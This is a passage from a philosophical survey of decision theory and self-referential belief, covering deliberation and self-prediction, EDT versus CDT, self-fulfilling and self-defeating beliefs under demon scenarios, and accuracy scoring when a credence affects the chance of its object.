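In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, Liu and Price argue that much of the dispute between the two sides is about words such as "belief" and "prediction". James Joyce accepts credences about one's own acts, but holds that a deliberating agent need not fit them to its prior evidence about what it will do. Liu and Price think this is in effect Levi's view. They argue that both views rest on the fact that people normally settle what they will do by considering what to do, not by studying themselves. If Joyce is right,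 an agent that has nearly always affirmed such theories may set that record aside while it decides. It would still have to respect the evidence for L, but it would not have to keep P(affirm) at 0.95 or P(X) at 0.855.

A weaker restriction allows the credences but requires the agent to treat its act as evidentially independent of the past. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses an argument for this restriction that Ahmed considers and rejects. A gambling addict knows that she has often given in to temptation, which is evidence that she will gamble tonight but gives her no reason to gamble. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that the restriction is unmotivated, and replies that an agent can use the past to predict its act without treating the past as a reason to act. The restriction also can't hold in the case of X if the probability of L stays at 0.9 whichever answer the agent gives, because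 H would then have a probability of at least 0.9 given an affirmation and at most 0.1 given a denial.

### Virtual options

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, asks what an agent's options are. The obvious candidates, acts such as raising one's arms, entail too much about the world, since anyone who raises their arms has arms and is not a brain in a vat. Someone who hated the thought of being a brain in a vat would then have a reason to raise their arms, because supposing that they raise them rules out their being one. Treating options as decisions to act doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can also be unsure what they have decided.

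Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot sends its motors a command that usually moves it left but may fail if the floor is slippery. In his model, each command has its own tag in the robot's probability function. The tag does not describe the command or anything else in the world, and it is logically independent of every ordinary claim. The robot learns from experience how likely it is to move left given the tag. Schwarz proposes that human choices work the same way, with these tags, or "virtual" propositions, as the options. When an agent chooses, it becomes certain only of the tag.

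This removes the logical conflict between X and the *option* of denying it. Let a* and d* be the tags for affirming and denying X. X is compatible with d*, so P(X | d*) can be above 0. Schwarz suggests his model might explain why people think of their choices as interventions from outside the natural order, but he leaves open whether it justifies that thought.

It does little to help someone who wants to affirm X. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that each tag will lead to the intended answer, and L is 90% likely in every case.

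- Choosing a* leads to a true answer with a probability of 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901.
- Choosing d* leads to a true answer with a probability of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999.

The agent's credence in X could stay at 0.855 given d* only if the agent were at least 85.5% confident that, if it chose to deny X, it would end up affirming X. An agent with ordinary control over its answers can't believe that.

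### Answers that survive deliberation

An agent that can have credences about its answer will usually revise them as it deliberates. In Brian Skyrms's model, which Fusco used to defend CDT, the agent starts with a credence in each option and calculates what each is worth. It becomes more confident of choosing any option that is worth more than its present state of indecision, and then calculates again. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes this as a feedback loop. Leaning towards an act gives the agent evidence about the world. That evidence changes the values of the acts, which changes how the agent leans. Richard Jeffrey held that the credences behind a choice are those the agent has at the end of deliberation, not at the start.

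The evidence-following rule uses the agent's present credence but doesn't specify at which stage of deliberation to take it. An answer is *stable* if the rule would still yield it after the agent became certain of giving it and updated its other credences.

X predicts that the agent will affirm X. X′, which combines L with a different claim about the past, predicts that the agent will deny X. With P(L) = 0.9, the agent's credence in each theory is 0.9 times their credence that they will give the answer it predicts. Under the rule, the agent should therefore affirm X when their credence that they will affirm it is above 5/9, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

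| Credence in giving the predicted answer | Credence in the theory | Recommended answer | Effect on that credence for X | Effect on that credence for X′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Affirm | Stays at 1 | Falls |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | Affirm | Rises | Falls |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | Affirm | Rises | Falls |
| 5/9 | 0.5 | Tie | None | None |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | Deny | Falls | Rises |
| 0 | 0 | Deny | Stays at 0 | Rises |

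Both answers to X are stable. An agent certain that it will affirm X has a credence of 0.9 in X, so it should affirm, and an agent certain that it will deny X has a credence of 0, so it should deny. Which answer an agent reaches depends on how confident it is at the start that it will affirm. An agent that starts at 95% moves towards affirming, and one that starts at 50% moves towards denying, because the dividing line is 5/9. Stronger evidence for L lowers that line, but never below one half.

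This is an awkward result for the evidence-following rule. Two agents with the same evidence about physics and the same love of truth could give opposite answers because they began with different guesses about themselves. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a defender of act credences who thinks it is always a mistake to decide whether to do something by asking how likely one is to do it. He thinks decision theory avoids this mistake because an act's probability doesn't enter into its expected value. EDT does avoid it here, since its values stay at 0.9 and 1 throughout deliberation. The evidence-following rule doesn't mention the act's probability either, but its value for affirming X is the probability of X, which is 0.9 × P(affirm).

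One could keep the rule and add a way of choosing between stable answers. Schwarz distinguishes a permissive form of CDT, on which any stable state is acceptable, from the form he prefers, which requires the *best* one. A similar requirement here would favour denial, because an agent that has settled on denying X is certain of being right, while one that has settled on affirming X expects to be right with a probability of 0.9. But an agent that starts out 95% confident that it will affirm X could not reach denial by following the rule, because the rule favours affirming as long as that confidence is above 5/9. Schwarz leaves open whether a stable state is acceptable only if the agent can reach it by deliberating.

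Neither answer to X′ is stable. If the agent is certain it will deny X′, its credence in X′ is 0.9 and it should affirm. If it is certain it will affirm X′, its credence in X′ is 0 and it should deny. An agent that became certain it would follow each new recommendation would switch back and forth forever, whereas one that adjusted P(deny) in small steps would settle at 5/9, where the rule assigns each answer a value of 0.5.

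Those values are far too optimistic. An affirmation of X′ is sure to be false, and a denial is true only if L is false. Schwarz mentions two views of indecision. It may be a mental state in which a chance process selects the act, or just uncertainty about what one will do. Suppose the first view is right and 1,000 agents reach the balance point. About 556 deny X′, of whom about 56 are right, and the other 444 or so affirm it and are all wrong. If all 1,000 had denied X′, about 100 would have been right. The agents at the balance point do worse than agents that simply deny X′, even though their own rule gives them no reason to change their minds.

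### When EDT forbids the option that is certainly best

EDT avoids these problems, but its support for denying X would count for less if EDT were wrong in general. Arif Ahmed and Jack Spencer argue in *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* (2020) that EDT is incompatible with options having *objective* values, which do not depend on what the agent knows. If options have such values, an agent that is certain which option has the highest should be allowed to choose it, but EDT sometimes forbids this. One of the two is inclined to respond by giving up EDT, and the other by giving up objective values.

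Newcomb's problem illustrates the conflict. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, define the *actual value* of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. Taking both boxes has an actual value $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever the opaque box contains. The agent knows this, but under EDT it should take one box. Schwarz, in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, measures the contents of the boxes in moral value instead of money. A morally perfect agent then knows that it objectively ought to take both boxes, but that choice is irrational under EDT. Schwarz finds this unappealing but not contradictory.

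An option can be rational to choose even when it certainly does not have the most actual value. In a case from Spencer and Wells, an envelope contains $40, and two boxes, A and B, contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put all $100 in B if she predicted that the agent would take A, all $100 in A if she predicted B, and $50 in each if she predicted the envelope. At least one box must contain $50 or more, so the envelope is certainly not the best option. Spencer and Wells still think the agent should take it, because an agent that takes a box will probably find it empty. Ahmed and Spencer's argument needs only the narrower principle about an option that is certainly best.

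For an agent that cares only about truth, an answer has an objective value of 1 if it would be true and 0 if it would be false. A denial of X would be true in every case, so it is certain to be at least as good as an affirmation, and EDT also recommends it.

With L, EDT can conflict with the principle that an agent may always choose the option it is certain is best. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, denying L would be correct whenever affirming it would be, so if denying L also earns a bonus of 0.01, denial is certain to be the better option. Yet EDT assigns a value of 0.9 to affirming L and only 0.11 to denying it, and its verdict seems the sensible one here. Someone who agrees has to reject either the principle or Lewis's account. Rejecting Lewis's account works because denial is no longer certain to be better if L would have kept its truth value. Either way, Ahmed and Spencer's argument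 provides no reason to affirm X.

### Paying for better news

David Lewis accused EDT of recommending that agents manage the news, like an ostrich with its head in the sand. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but they think Newcomb's problem is a poor example because other theories also recommend taking one box, so they offer a different case.

Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes red or green. The chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain he would make the same choice each time. He now sees a red light.

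If John does not pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, there are two possibilities:

- Both lights are red. The second is uninformative because he rigged it, so torture is 90% likely.
- The first light was green and the second is red. The two cancel out, so torture is 50% likely.

John can't tell which of these he is in, so if he pays, his credence in torture should be between 0.5 and 0.9. If he weights each possible history by the number of red lights he sees in it, his credence is about 0.87. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, provided he cares enough about torture compared with a dollar. Under CDT, he should keep the dollar, because the coin has already landed and the money buys him only a less informative light.

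Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument depends on a disputed view about evidence. Some philosophers think that facts about one's own place in a history cannot bear on which history is actual. On that view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, which is equally likely whether or not he pays. His credence in torture is then about 0.84 either way, so under EDT he should not pay. They also say that requiring a choice to be stable would probably change EDT's verdict too, but they are sceptical of such requirements because some cases have no stable option.

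In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow warns against confusing control over one's credence in a claim with control over whether the claim is true. In his example, two boxes each contain $100 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take the left one, and $10 if she foresaw the right. As the agent leans towards the left box, it becomes more confident of finding $100, but it would get the same amount from either box. Denying X might look like the same mistake, because an agent that leans towards denying X likewise becomes less confident of X without affecting the laws or the past.

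But unlike the two boxes, the two answers to X do not always have the same result. If L is false, only a denial is true, and the 10% chance that L is false accounts for the whole difference between 1 and 0.9.

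## Beliefs that make themselves true or false

An agent that must answer "yes" or "no" can't abstain, but an agent forming a belief can believe a claim, disbelieve it (i.e. believe its negation) or suspend judgment. Suspending judgment matters when the truth of the claim depends on whether the agent believes it.

Two demons illustrate each kind of dependence. The first, the *helpful* demon, comes from a case by Morten Dahlback that Tal and Silva quote in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*. A demon that never lies tells an agent that it will read the agent's mind, toss a coin, and make the coin land whichever way the agent believes it will. Suppose it will also make the coin land tails if the agent suspends judgment. The second, the *contrary* demon, makes the coin land tails if the agent believes it will land heads, and heads otherwise.

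| Attitude to "the coin will land heads" | Helpful demon | Contrary demon |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Heads, so the belief is true | Tails, so the belief is false |
| Disbelieve | Tails, so the disbelief is correct | Heads, so the disbelief is mistaken |
| Suspend judgment | Tails, and no error | Heads, and no error |

Believing heads is *self-fulfilling* with the helpful demon and *self-defeating* with the contrary one. Everyday beliefs can also be self-fulfilling, as when a teacher's expectation that a class will do well leads it to do well. The philosopher Roy Sorensen describes a student whose confidence would be self-defeating, because he studies, and so passes, only if he is not sure that he will pass.

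Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false belief 0 and suspending judgment something in between. With the helpful demon, believing and disbelieving are each worth 1, so suspending is the worst option. With the contrary demon, they are each worth 0, so suspending is the best. EDT and CDT agree on this because the demon's action is an effect of what the agent believes. This dispute is therefore about whether the results of holding a belief can make it rational, or whether only the evidence the agent already has can do so, and not about which kinds of dependence matter.

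### Believing ahead of the evidence

The philosopher J. David Velleman thinks an agent in the helpful demon's position is permitted to believe heads before it has any evidence for heads. Antill (2016) reconstructs his argument in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*. On this reconstruction, rules about evidence exist to help people reach the truth, so they have no reason to forbid *forming* a belief that would be true, though they may need to forbid *keeping* a belief without evidence. Once the agent believes heads, its belief and the demon's promise together are excellent evidence for heads. In Velleman's phrase, the agent is "running toward the evidence". The same argument applies to tails, so Velleman thinks the agent may believe whichever it prefers.

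This looks like believing at will, which Bernard Williams argued is impossible. He thought that people who knew they had acquired a belief without regard to its truth could not go on treating it as a belief. Velleman answers with Barbara Winters's distinction between what produces a belief and what sustains it. A wish can produce the belief in heads, and evidence can then sustain it.

Paul Grice objects that the evidence for such a belief comes only after the belief. Suppose that whether Grice goes to London depends on whether he accepts that he will go. To have good evidence that he will go, he must already have accepted it. Other people could use his acceptance as evidence, but he can't use it as his grounds for accepting that he will go.

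Antill shows that this reasoning seems to support a stronger conclusion, that the agent should disbelieve heads. When the agent begins to deliberate, it does not believe heads, and with the helpful demon the coin lands heads only if the agent believes it will. So the agent's evidence seems to favour tails. But the same reasoning fails badly with the contrary demon. In that case the agent's lack of belief is evidence for heads, so by this reasoning it should believe heads, which guarantees that the coin lands tails.

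Antill argues that the bootstrapping charge treats deliberation as a function, with fixed beliefs as inputs and a new belief as the output. How the coin lands depends on the output, so the output can't be one of the inputs. But if the agent may consider what it is coming to believe, its deliberation is circular. To find out how the coin will land, it must find out whether it believes the coin will land heads. Antill follows Gareth Evans in holding that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, so the agent must go back to asking how the coin will land. Antill concludes that the evidence supports no attitude, not even suspending judgment, because suspending judgment means taking the evidence to be insufficient, and this deliberation never gets far enough to assess the evidence.

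This conclusion is too strong for an agent that knows something about its own habits. If it has met the helpful demon a hundred times and ended up believing heads 95 times, it has ordinary evidence that it will believe heads again, and therefore that the coin will land heads. As Tal and Silva point out, an agent that knows what it will believe has no puzzle to solve. The circularity is a problem only for an agent that can predict its belief only by settling the question.

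### True beliefs and true claims

Antill also thinks Velleman conflates the aim of acquiring a true belief with the aim of believing what is true. The two aims usually coincide because most claims are true or false whatever anyone believes. For example, the way to ensure you have a true belief about whether it rained last night is to find out whether it did.

With the helpful demon, the agent can be sure of acquiring a true belief without finding out how the coin will land. The demon's promise shows that a belief in either heads or tails would be true. It does not show which way the coin will land, and nothing could show that it will land both ways. Antill argues that sufficient reasons for believing heads must also be reasons against believing tails, and the promise does not support one belief over the other.

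Choosing between actions differs from choosing between beliefs because two incompatible actions can be equally good, but two incompatible claims can't both be true. Lemonade and iced tea, for example, may be equally good for someone who is thirsty, so thirst can justify drinking either. The agent's preferences don't help in choosing what to believe, since wanting heads is no evidence for heads.

Antill's *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018) adds that both aims can concern how the coin will land after the agent has formed its belief, so they do not differ in timing. One aim requires the agent to establish how the coin will in fact land, and the other requires the agent to establish only that its belief would be true.

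Antill thinks the second aim, believing what is true, is the one that matters for belief, partly because the first would make belief too much like guessing. On Horowitz's account of guessing, an agent facing the helpful demon could presumably guess either heads or tails if its guess controlled the coin. A truth-directed agent that only has to give an answer is in a similar position. If Antill is right, it may answer "heads" without being entitled to believe it.

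But aiming to believe what is true leads to a false belief in the case of the contrary demon. As long as the agent suspends judgment, the coin is going to land heads, and the agent can work this out. If it then believes heads because heads is true, the coin will land tails. Anyone who adopts this aim also needs a rule against beliefs that the agent knows would be false if the agent held them.

Antill argues that people should believe whichever self-fulfilling claim would be best if true. In the main example, a millionaire offers a person a million dollars for believing that they will be a millionaire. Antill says the person should believe it, because being a millionaire would be good and believing it would make it true. The rule helps here but not in the coin case, if the agent cares only about truth and not about how the coin lands.

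### Two beliefs on the same evidence

*Uniqueness* is the thesis that a body of evidence makes at most one attitude towards a claim rational. *Permissivism* denies this. Uniqueness is false if an agent facing the helpful demon may rationally either believe or disbelieve heads.

In *Another Argument against Uniqueness*, Raleigh defends permissivism with a principle close to Velleman's. The principle is that someone who knows their belief in a claim would be true is permitted to believe it, unless they have evidence that undermines this knowledge as a basis for belief. Raleigh's main example is a newly switched-on android that knows innately that all its beliefs are innate. It therefore knows that the claim "I have at least one non-innate belief" is currently false. But it also knows that any new belief will be non-innate, so believing the claim would make it true. By Raleigh's principle, the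 android is permitted either to keep its innate disbelief or to form the new belief.

The android example has an advantage over the demon example because the android's claim, given its content, becomes true as soon as the android believes it. If the demon takes even a moment to act, the agent's belief may be false for that moment, and it is harder to defend forming a belief that one knows will start out false.

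This position is bold even by permissivist standards. *Epistemic freedom revisited* notes that some permissivists let two people disagree reasonably about the same evidence, or let one person choose between reasonable ways of weighing it. Raleigh's principle lets one person reasonably believe either answer while using a single standard for weighing the evidence.

Someone might reject the principle on the grounds that rational belief depends only on what the evidence indicates is actually true. Raleigh replies that this view would also permit someone to believe "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining" if their evidence showed that it was true, even though believing it would make it false. It seems even clearer that people should not hold beliefs they know would be false than that they may hold beliefs they know would be true.

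This reply works against anyone who thinks that evidence for a claim is always *enough* to make believing it rational, but not against someone who thinks such evidence is necessary but not enough. They can require evidence and also forbid beliefs that the agent knows would be false, which rules out the belief about the rain without permitting the belief in heads.

In *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions*, Muralidharan (2021) defends Uniqueness by denying that epistemic rationality governs belief in self-fulfilling cases. On this view, epistemic rationality is about tracking truths that do not depend on the mind, so forming a true belief is not enough. Muralidharan argues that self-fulfilling cases differ from others in what forming the belief is like, in the norms that guide it and in how it relates to the evidence. The coin is then not a counterexample to Uniqueness, because neither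 belief is epistemically rational or irrational. But the restriction to mind-independent truths is hard to accept as a general rule. "I have at least one belief" is true whenever someone believes it, and believing it seems about as rational as a belief can be.

A different test is whether it makes sense to act on the belief. In Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, Friedrich knows that his workday has only a 5% chance of being terrible. He also knows that if he firmly believed it would be terrible, he would become depressed and the day almost certainly would be terrible. After a terrible day he has to see his therapist, which would mean cancelling lunch with his in-laws. Marxen assumes that if it is rational to believe a claim, it is rational to act as if the claim is probably true. But it would be silly for Friedrich to cancel lunch now, so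 it is not rational for him to believe the day will be terrible.

A defender of Raleigh's principle can reply that cancelling lunch would make sense if Friedrich did hold the belief. But this makes the permission to believe odd. When ordinary evidence permits an agent to believe something, the agent may also rely on it before forming the belief. With the helpful demon, an undecided agent has no reason to bet on heads at worse than even odds unless it is also going to believe heads.

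Another objection concerns *closure*, the principle that rational belief extends to certain consequences of what it is rational to believe. Marxen, in *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, argues that two attractive principles clash:

- If a claim is rational to believe, so is the weaker claim that results from adding "or" and another claim to it.
- If a claim is likely to be true if believed, it is rational to believe.

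The helpful demon case shows how this could happen. The second principle implies that it is rational to believe that the coin will land heads. The first then implies that it is rational to believe that the coin will land heads or it will snow in Cairo tomorrow. But if the agent believes this weaker claim without believing that the coin will land heads, the demon will make the coin land tails, and the weaker claim will almost certainly be false. Marxen gives up the second principle and concludes that rationality is a guide to truths that do not depend on belief.

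In *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, Silva (2023) argues that some self-fulfilling beliefs are rational and that their rationality does not conflict with a compelling closure principle. If Silva is right, a person can rationally form and hold a belief without strong evidence for it, so rational belief does not require sufficient evidence. One form of closure is clearly harmless. Suppose an agent already believes the coin will land heads, and infers that the coin will land heads or it will snow in Cairo. The demon will make the coin land heads, so the inferred belief will also be true. Closure causes trouble only if it lets the agent believe the weaker claim without believing the coin will land heads.

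### Guaranteed truths that an agent should not believe

A claim is *infallible* for someone if they cannot believe it falsely. The *doctrine of infallibility* is the view that anyone who knows that a claim is infallible for them may believe it. Willard-Kyle makes a strong case for the doctrine in *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility* before rejecting it. On one reading, Descartes relies on the doctrine when he concludes that he exists because he could not be wrong in thinking so. The doctrine also follows from a stronger principle, much like Raleigh's, that seems to explain why it is fine to believe either heads or tails when a friendly demon controls the coin.

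Willard-Kyle's counterexamples are beliefs about the quality of one's own beliefs. Suppose that a belief becomes irrational whenever you believe it is irrational. Someone with a rational belief about the weather could then add the belief "My belief about the weather is irrational", and the new belief would have to be true. But adding it would make a rational belief irrational for no reason.

Many philosophers deny that it is so easy to make a belief irrational. So Willard-Kyle introduces the word "besmirched" for a belief with any epistemic flaw. If you think one of your beliefs is flawed but continue to hold it, that belief surely has at least a slight flaw. If so, "My belief about the weather is besmirched" is infallible, but someone whose belief about the weather is flawless still should not believe it. Someone who thinks the tension is a flaw only in the whole set of beliefs can apply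 the same argument to the set.

This also counts against Raleigh's principle, since the person knows that the new belief would be true. Raleigh's exception for undermining evidence doesn't avoid the problem, because the person may have no such evidence.

Willard-Kyle considers three ways to restrict the doctrine, and finds a problem with each:

- One could exclude beliefs that help make themselves true. This would also exclude "I am thinking", which is a model of a good infallible belief.
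- One could exclude only beliefs that *cause* themselves to be true. This would exclude the belief in heads, and it might not exclude the belief about being besmirched, whose truth seems to follow from the meaning of the word.
- One could require that disbelieving the claim would be a mistake. This keeps "I exist" but excludes the belief in heads, since disbelieving heads would also be correct.

Willard-Kyle still thinks that believing heads is permissible, but has no principle to explain why. The counterexamples also assume that something besides accuracy matters to how good a set of beliefs is. An agent that values only true beliefs would gain one and lose none by believing that its belief about the weather is besmirched. So the argument shows that a rational believer can't care only about having true beliefs, but not that an agent that cares only about them is making a mistake by its own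 standards.

### When every belief would be false

With the contrary demon, believing heads or believing tails makes that belief false, so no rule that tells the agent to believe one or the other can give it a true belief, however much evidence it has.

Tal and Silva discuss an example that goes back to the medieval philosopher John Buridan. Galileo considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". He has never considered it before, so he knows that he does not believe it, and therefore that it is true. But if he came to believe it, it would be false. Earl Conee argues that Galileo should suspend judgment, because that is the only way to avoid every mistake. He gives up nothing, since he could not have had a true belief about the sentence anyway. Conee calls such a claim "evident, but rationally unacceptable".

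Conee thus separates having evidence that establishes a claim from having sufficient reason to accept it. The two nearly always go together, but Galileo has the evidence without sufficient reason to accept the claim, and so does an agent that suspends judgment about the contrary demon's coin.

Whether suspending judgment avoids the problem depends on what it involves. If it means judging that the evidence is insufficient, as Antill's account suggests, the agent would be making a mistake, because its evidence clearly supports heads. If it only means leaving the question open, the agent makes no mistake, but it leaves open a question that it can see how to answer. An agent that must say "heads" or "tails", and whose answer controls the coin in the same way, doesn't have this option.

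### Requiring that the agent could know

Philosophers have mostly written about self-fulfilling and self-defeating beliefs separately. Tal and Silva ask whether one rule can handle both. They start with *simple evidentialism*, the view that it is rational to believe a claim on a given body of evidence exactly when that evidence strongly supports it. With the contrary demon, no attitude is stable under this rule, because either belief makes the evidence count against that belief, and suspending judgment makes the evidence support heads. Similarly, neither answer to X′, the theory that predicts its own denial, was stable under the evidence-following rule.

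Tal and Silva draw on Conee's idea that reasons for belief concern gaining knowledge, and add a second condition, that the agent is in a position to know the claim. Nobody can know a falsehood, so an agent that knows its belief in heads would be false is not in a position to know heads. The same is true of tails, so the agent should suspend judgment, as Conee says.

The helpful demon case is harder for this rule. Suppose the agent has no idea what it will end up believing, and its evidence favors neither heads nor tails, so it should suspend judgment. But once it suspends, it can see that the coin will land tails, so it should believe tails, and it can keep that belief. The rule thus tells the agent to adopt an attitude that it knows it will have to abandon immediately. This would not happen if the demon tossed the coin fairly whenever the agent suspended, because the evidence would then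 remain balanced and the agent could go on suspending.

Tal and Silva think this two-step revision removes much of the rule's advantage. Simple evidentialism was criticised for recommending beliefs the agent must then give up, and the amended rule does something similar. They also suggest that constant revision may not be so bad. Galileo's sentence is about what he believes *now*, so he may have to keep updating his view of it, as people do with the weather. This defence is less convincing for a single coin toss, where the agent needs the right attitude at the moment the demon reads its mind. Tal and Silva acknowledge that claims about the future may be harder for simple evidentialism, but they describe a graded case in which the amended rule also requires a long series of revisions.

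They then consider dropping the requirement that the evidence support the claim. Under the simplified rule, a belief is rational exactly when the evidence puts the agent in a position to know it. With the helpful demon, the agent knows that whichever side it believes in, its belief will be true and backed by good evidence, so it is in a position to know either.

| When it is rational to believe a claim | Helpful demon, with balanced evidence | Contrary demon |
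|---|---|---|
| The evidence strongly supports it | Suspend, then believe tails | No stable attitude |
| The evidence strongly supports it and the agent is in a position to know it | Suspend, then believe tails | Suspend |
| The evidence puts the agent in a position to know it | Believe either | Suspend |

The simplified rule gives the verdicts many people find intuitive in both cases. Tal and Silva argue that it is still a form of evidentialism, because the agent relies on evidence about what it would know if it believed the claim. They count this as evidence about the claim itself, though not about whether the claim is true. Antill would say that such evidence serves only the aim of acquiring a true belief, so the simplified rule favors that aim without settling which aim matters. The rule also seems to permit the belief that one's belief about the weather is besmirched, since someone who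 formed that belief would apparently know it.

The rule also has a more general problem, which is that it counts every false belief as irrational, even if excellent evidence has misled the believer. To avoid this, Tal and Silva consider a weaker version, on which a belief is rational unless the evidence makes it rational to think that one is *not* in a position to know it. But a one-year-old who lacks the concept of being in a position to know can't rationally think that, so on this version the child could rationally believe anything.

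## Choosing a degree of belief that affects the truth of its object

An agent that can have any credence between 0 and 1 has more ways to limit its errors than one that must believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment. Accuracy-based decision theories treat credences as options and their accuracy as the only thing of value. Few people can adopt a credence at will, but we can still ask which credence would do best.

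### The quadratic score

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier* (or quadratic) score, which is also used to grade weather forecasts. A credence of q in a claim scores −(1 − q)² if the claim is true and −q² if it is false. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1.

Suppose the agent's present credence is 0.7, and the truth of the claim doesn't depend on which credence it adopts.

| Credence adopted | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score |
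|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

The agent does best by keeping the credence it has. Moving up to 1 would gain 0.09 if the claim is true but lose 0.51 if it is false. In general, for an agent whose present credence is p, the expected score of q is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

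Only the first term depends on q, and it is highest when q equals p. This makes the quadratic score a *proper* scoring rule. Absolute distance from the truth is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. An agent with a credence of 0.7 expects to be 0.42 away from the truth if it keeps that credence, but only 0.30 away if it moves to 1.

### When the chance depends on the credence

Now suppose that adopting a credence of q gives the claim a chance of f(q). The expected score of q becomes

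−(q − f(q))² − f(q)(1 − f(q)).

Both terms now depend on q. The first penalizes any gap between the credence and the chance. The second penalizes unpredictability, and it is greatest when the chance is 1/2 and zero when the chance is 0 or 1. An agent can therefore improve its score by matching its credence to the chance or by making the outcome easier to predict.

Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) contains the best-known examples. In Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who is more likely to promote her if she lacks confidence, and she can't fake it. If her credence that she will be promoted is q, her chance of promotion is 1 − q. Her expected score is

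−(1 − q)³ − q³ = −1 + 3q − 3q²,

which is highest at q = 1/2, where it is −0.25. If Alice were certain that she would be promoted, she would certainly not be, and would score −1. A credence of 1/2 is also the only *fixed point*, meaning a credence that equals the chance it produces.

In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of making it equals his credence q that he will. Every credence is a fixed point, so the first penalty is always 0 and the expected score is −q(1 − q). This is highest when q is 0 or 1 and lowest when q is 1/2. Bob should therefore be certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail, and if he cares only about accuracy, he has no reason to prefer certainty of success.

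Reaber argues in *Rational Feedback* that a rational credence must be a fixed point. The argument relies on David Lewis's Principal Principle, which roughly requires an agent that knows a claim's chance is c to have credence c in that claim. An agent that knows its credence is q, and knows the function f from its credence to the claim's chance, knows that the chance is f(q). Its credence should therefore be f(q), so q must equal f(q). If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, because f(q) − q is at least 0 when q = 0 and at most 0 when q = 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere.

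The argument doesn't settle which fixed point to choose when there are several. Reaber considers rules such as choosing the fixed point closest to 1/2 or the one farthest from it. In Leap, the first rule selects 1/2, the least accurate option, and the second leaves a tie between 0 and 1. Reaber objects that such rules are bound to be incomplete and may conflict with what an agent has learned from experience. On the standard account of learning, an agent should adopt whatever degree of belief its evidence leads it to. Reaber finds this answer uninformative because the agent's evidence may have to include how it will respond to that evidence.

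Accuracy and the fixed-point requirement can also conflict outright, as they do in a slight variant of Leap that is not from Greaves. Suppose Bob's chance of success is 0.1 + 0.8q, so greater confidence raises his chance but never guarantees success.

| Bob's credence | His chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | −0.154 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.10 |

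The only fixed point is 0.5, and it has the worst expected score of any credence. If Bob is certain that he will succeed, he is overconfident by 0.1, but he also makes his success much more predictable.

Bob can't easily remain certain, however. If he knows his credence is 1, he knows his chance of success is 0.9, which gives him reason to lower his credence to 0.9. His chance then falls to 0.82, and if he keeps adjusting, his credence approaches 0.5. Each step looks like an improvement if he takes his chance as given, but it lowers his expected score. As with beliefs that make themselves true, EDT and CDT agree about this case, because Bob's confidence causally affects his success.

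### When the credence is only evidence

In Greaves's Arrogance case, the agent's credence is evidence about whether the claim is true but doesn't affect whether it is true. EDT and CDT then differ on which credence the agent should adopt. Suppose, for example, that a claim is about the agent's past, that its probability given that the agent adopts a credence of q is 1 − q, and that the agent's initial credence is 0.2.

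An accuracy theory based on EDT treats this like Promotion and recommends 1/2. One based on CDT holds the past fixed. If the agent's credence is 0.2, the expected score of q is −0.2(1 − q)² − 0.8q², so the agent should keep its credence of 0.2. But once the agent notices that it has settled on 0.2, its evidence makes the claim 80% likely. If it moves to 0.8, the causal theory recommends keeping 0.8, but once the agent notices that it has settled there, its evidence makes the claim 20% likely again. Only a credence of 1/2 is stable. Reaber thinks that rationality requires a fixed point in cases like this too, even if the claim is about a past that the agent could not influence.

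This may not favour the evidential theory, which has an odd result when the link runs the other way. Suppose the probability of the claim given a credence of q is q, as in Leap, and the agent starts with a credence of 0.6. The causal theory permits the agent to stay there. The evidential theory recommends moving to 0 or 1, so the agent should become certain, one way or the other, about a settled fact without investigating it. This looks a lot like managing the news, which Lewis accused EDT of recommending.

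### A theory that entails the agent's credence in it

The next case is modelled on X and doesn't come from Greaves. Here the connection is logical. Let Y be the conjunction of L (the deterministic laws) and H_c, where H_c is the claim that L and the past state together entail that the agent's credence in Y is c. By the same reasoning as for X, Y is true exactly when L is true and the agent's credence in Y is c. Suppose again that L is 90% likely whichever credence the agent adopts. Then Y is 90% likely if the agent's credence in Y is c, and certainly false otherwise.

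If c is 0.9, the expected scores are:

| Credence in Y | Probability of Y given that credence | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any c above 0, a credence of 0 makes Y false and earns a perfect score of 0, however strong the evidence for L. If L were 99.9% likely and c were 0.999, adopting c would have an expected score of about −0.001, which is worse.

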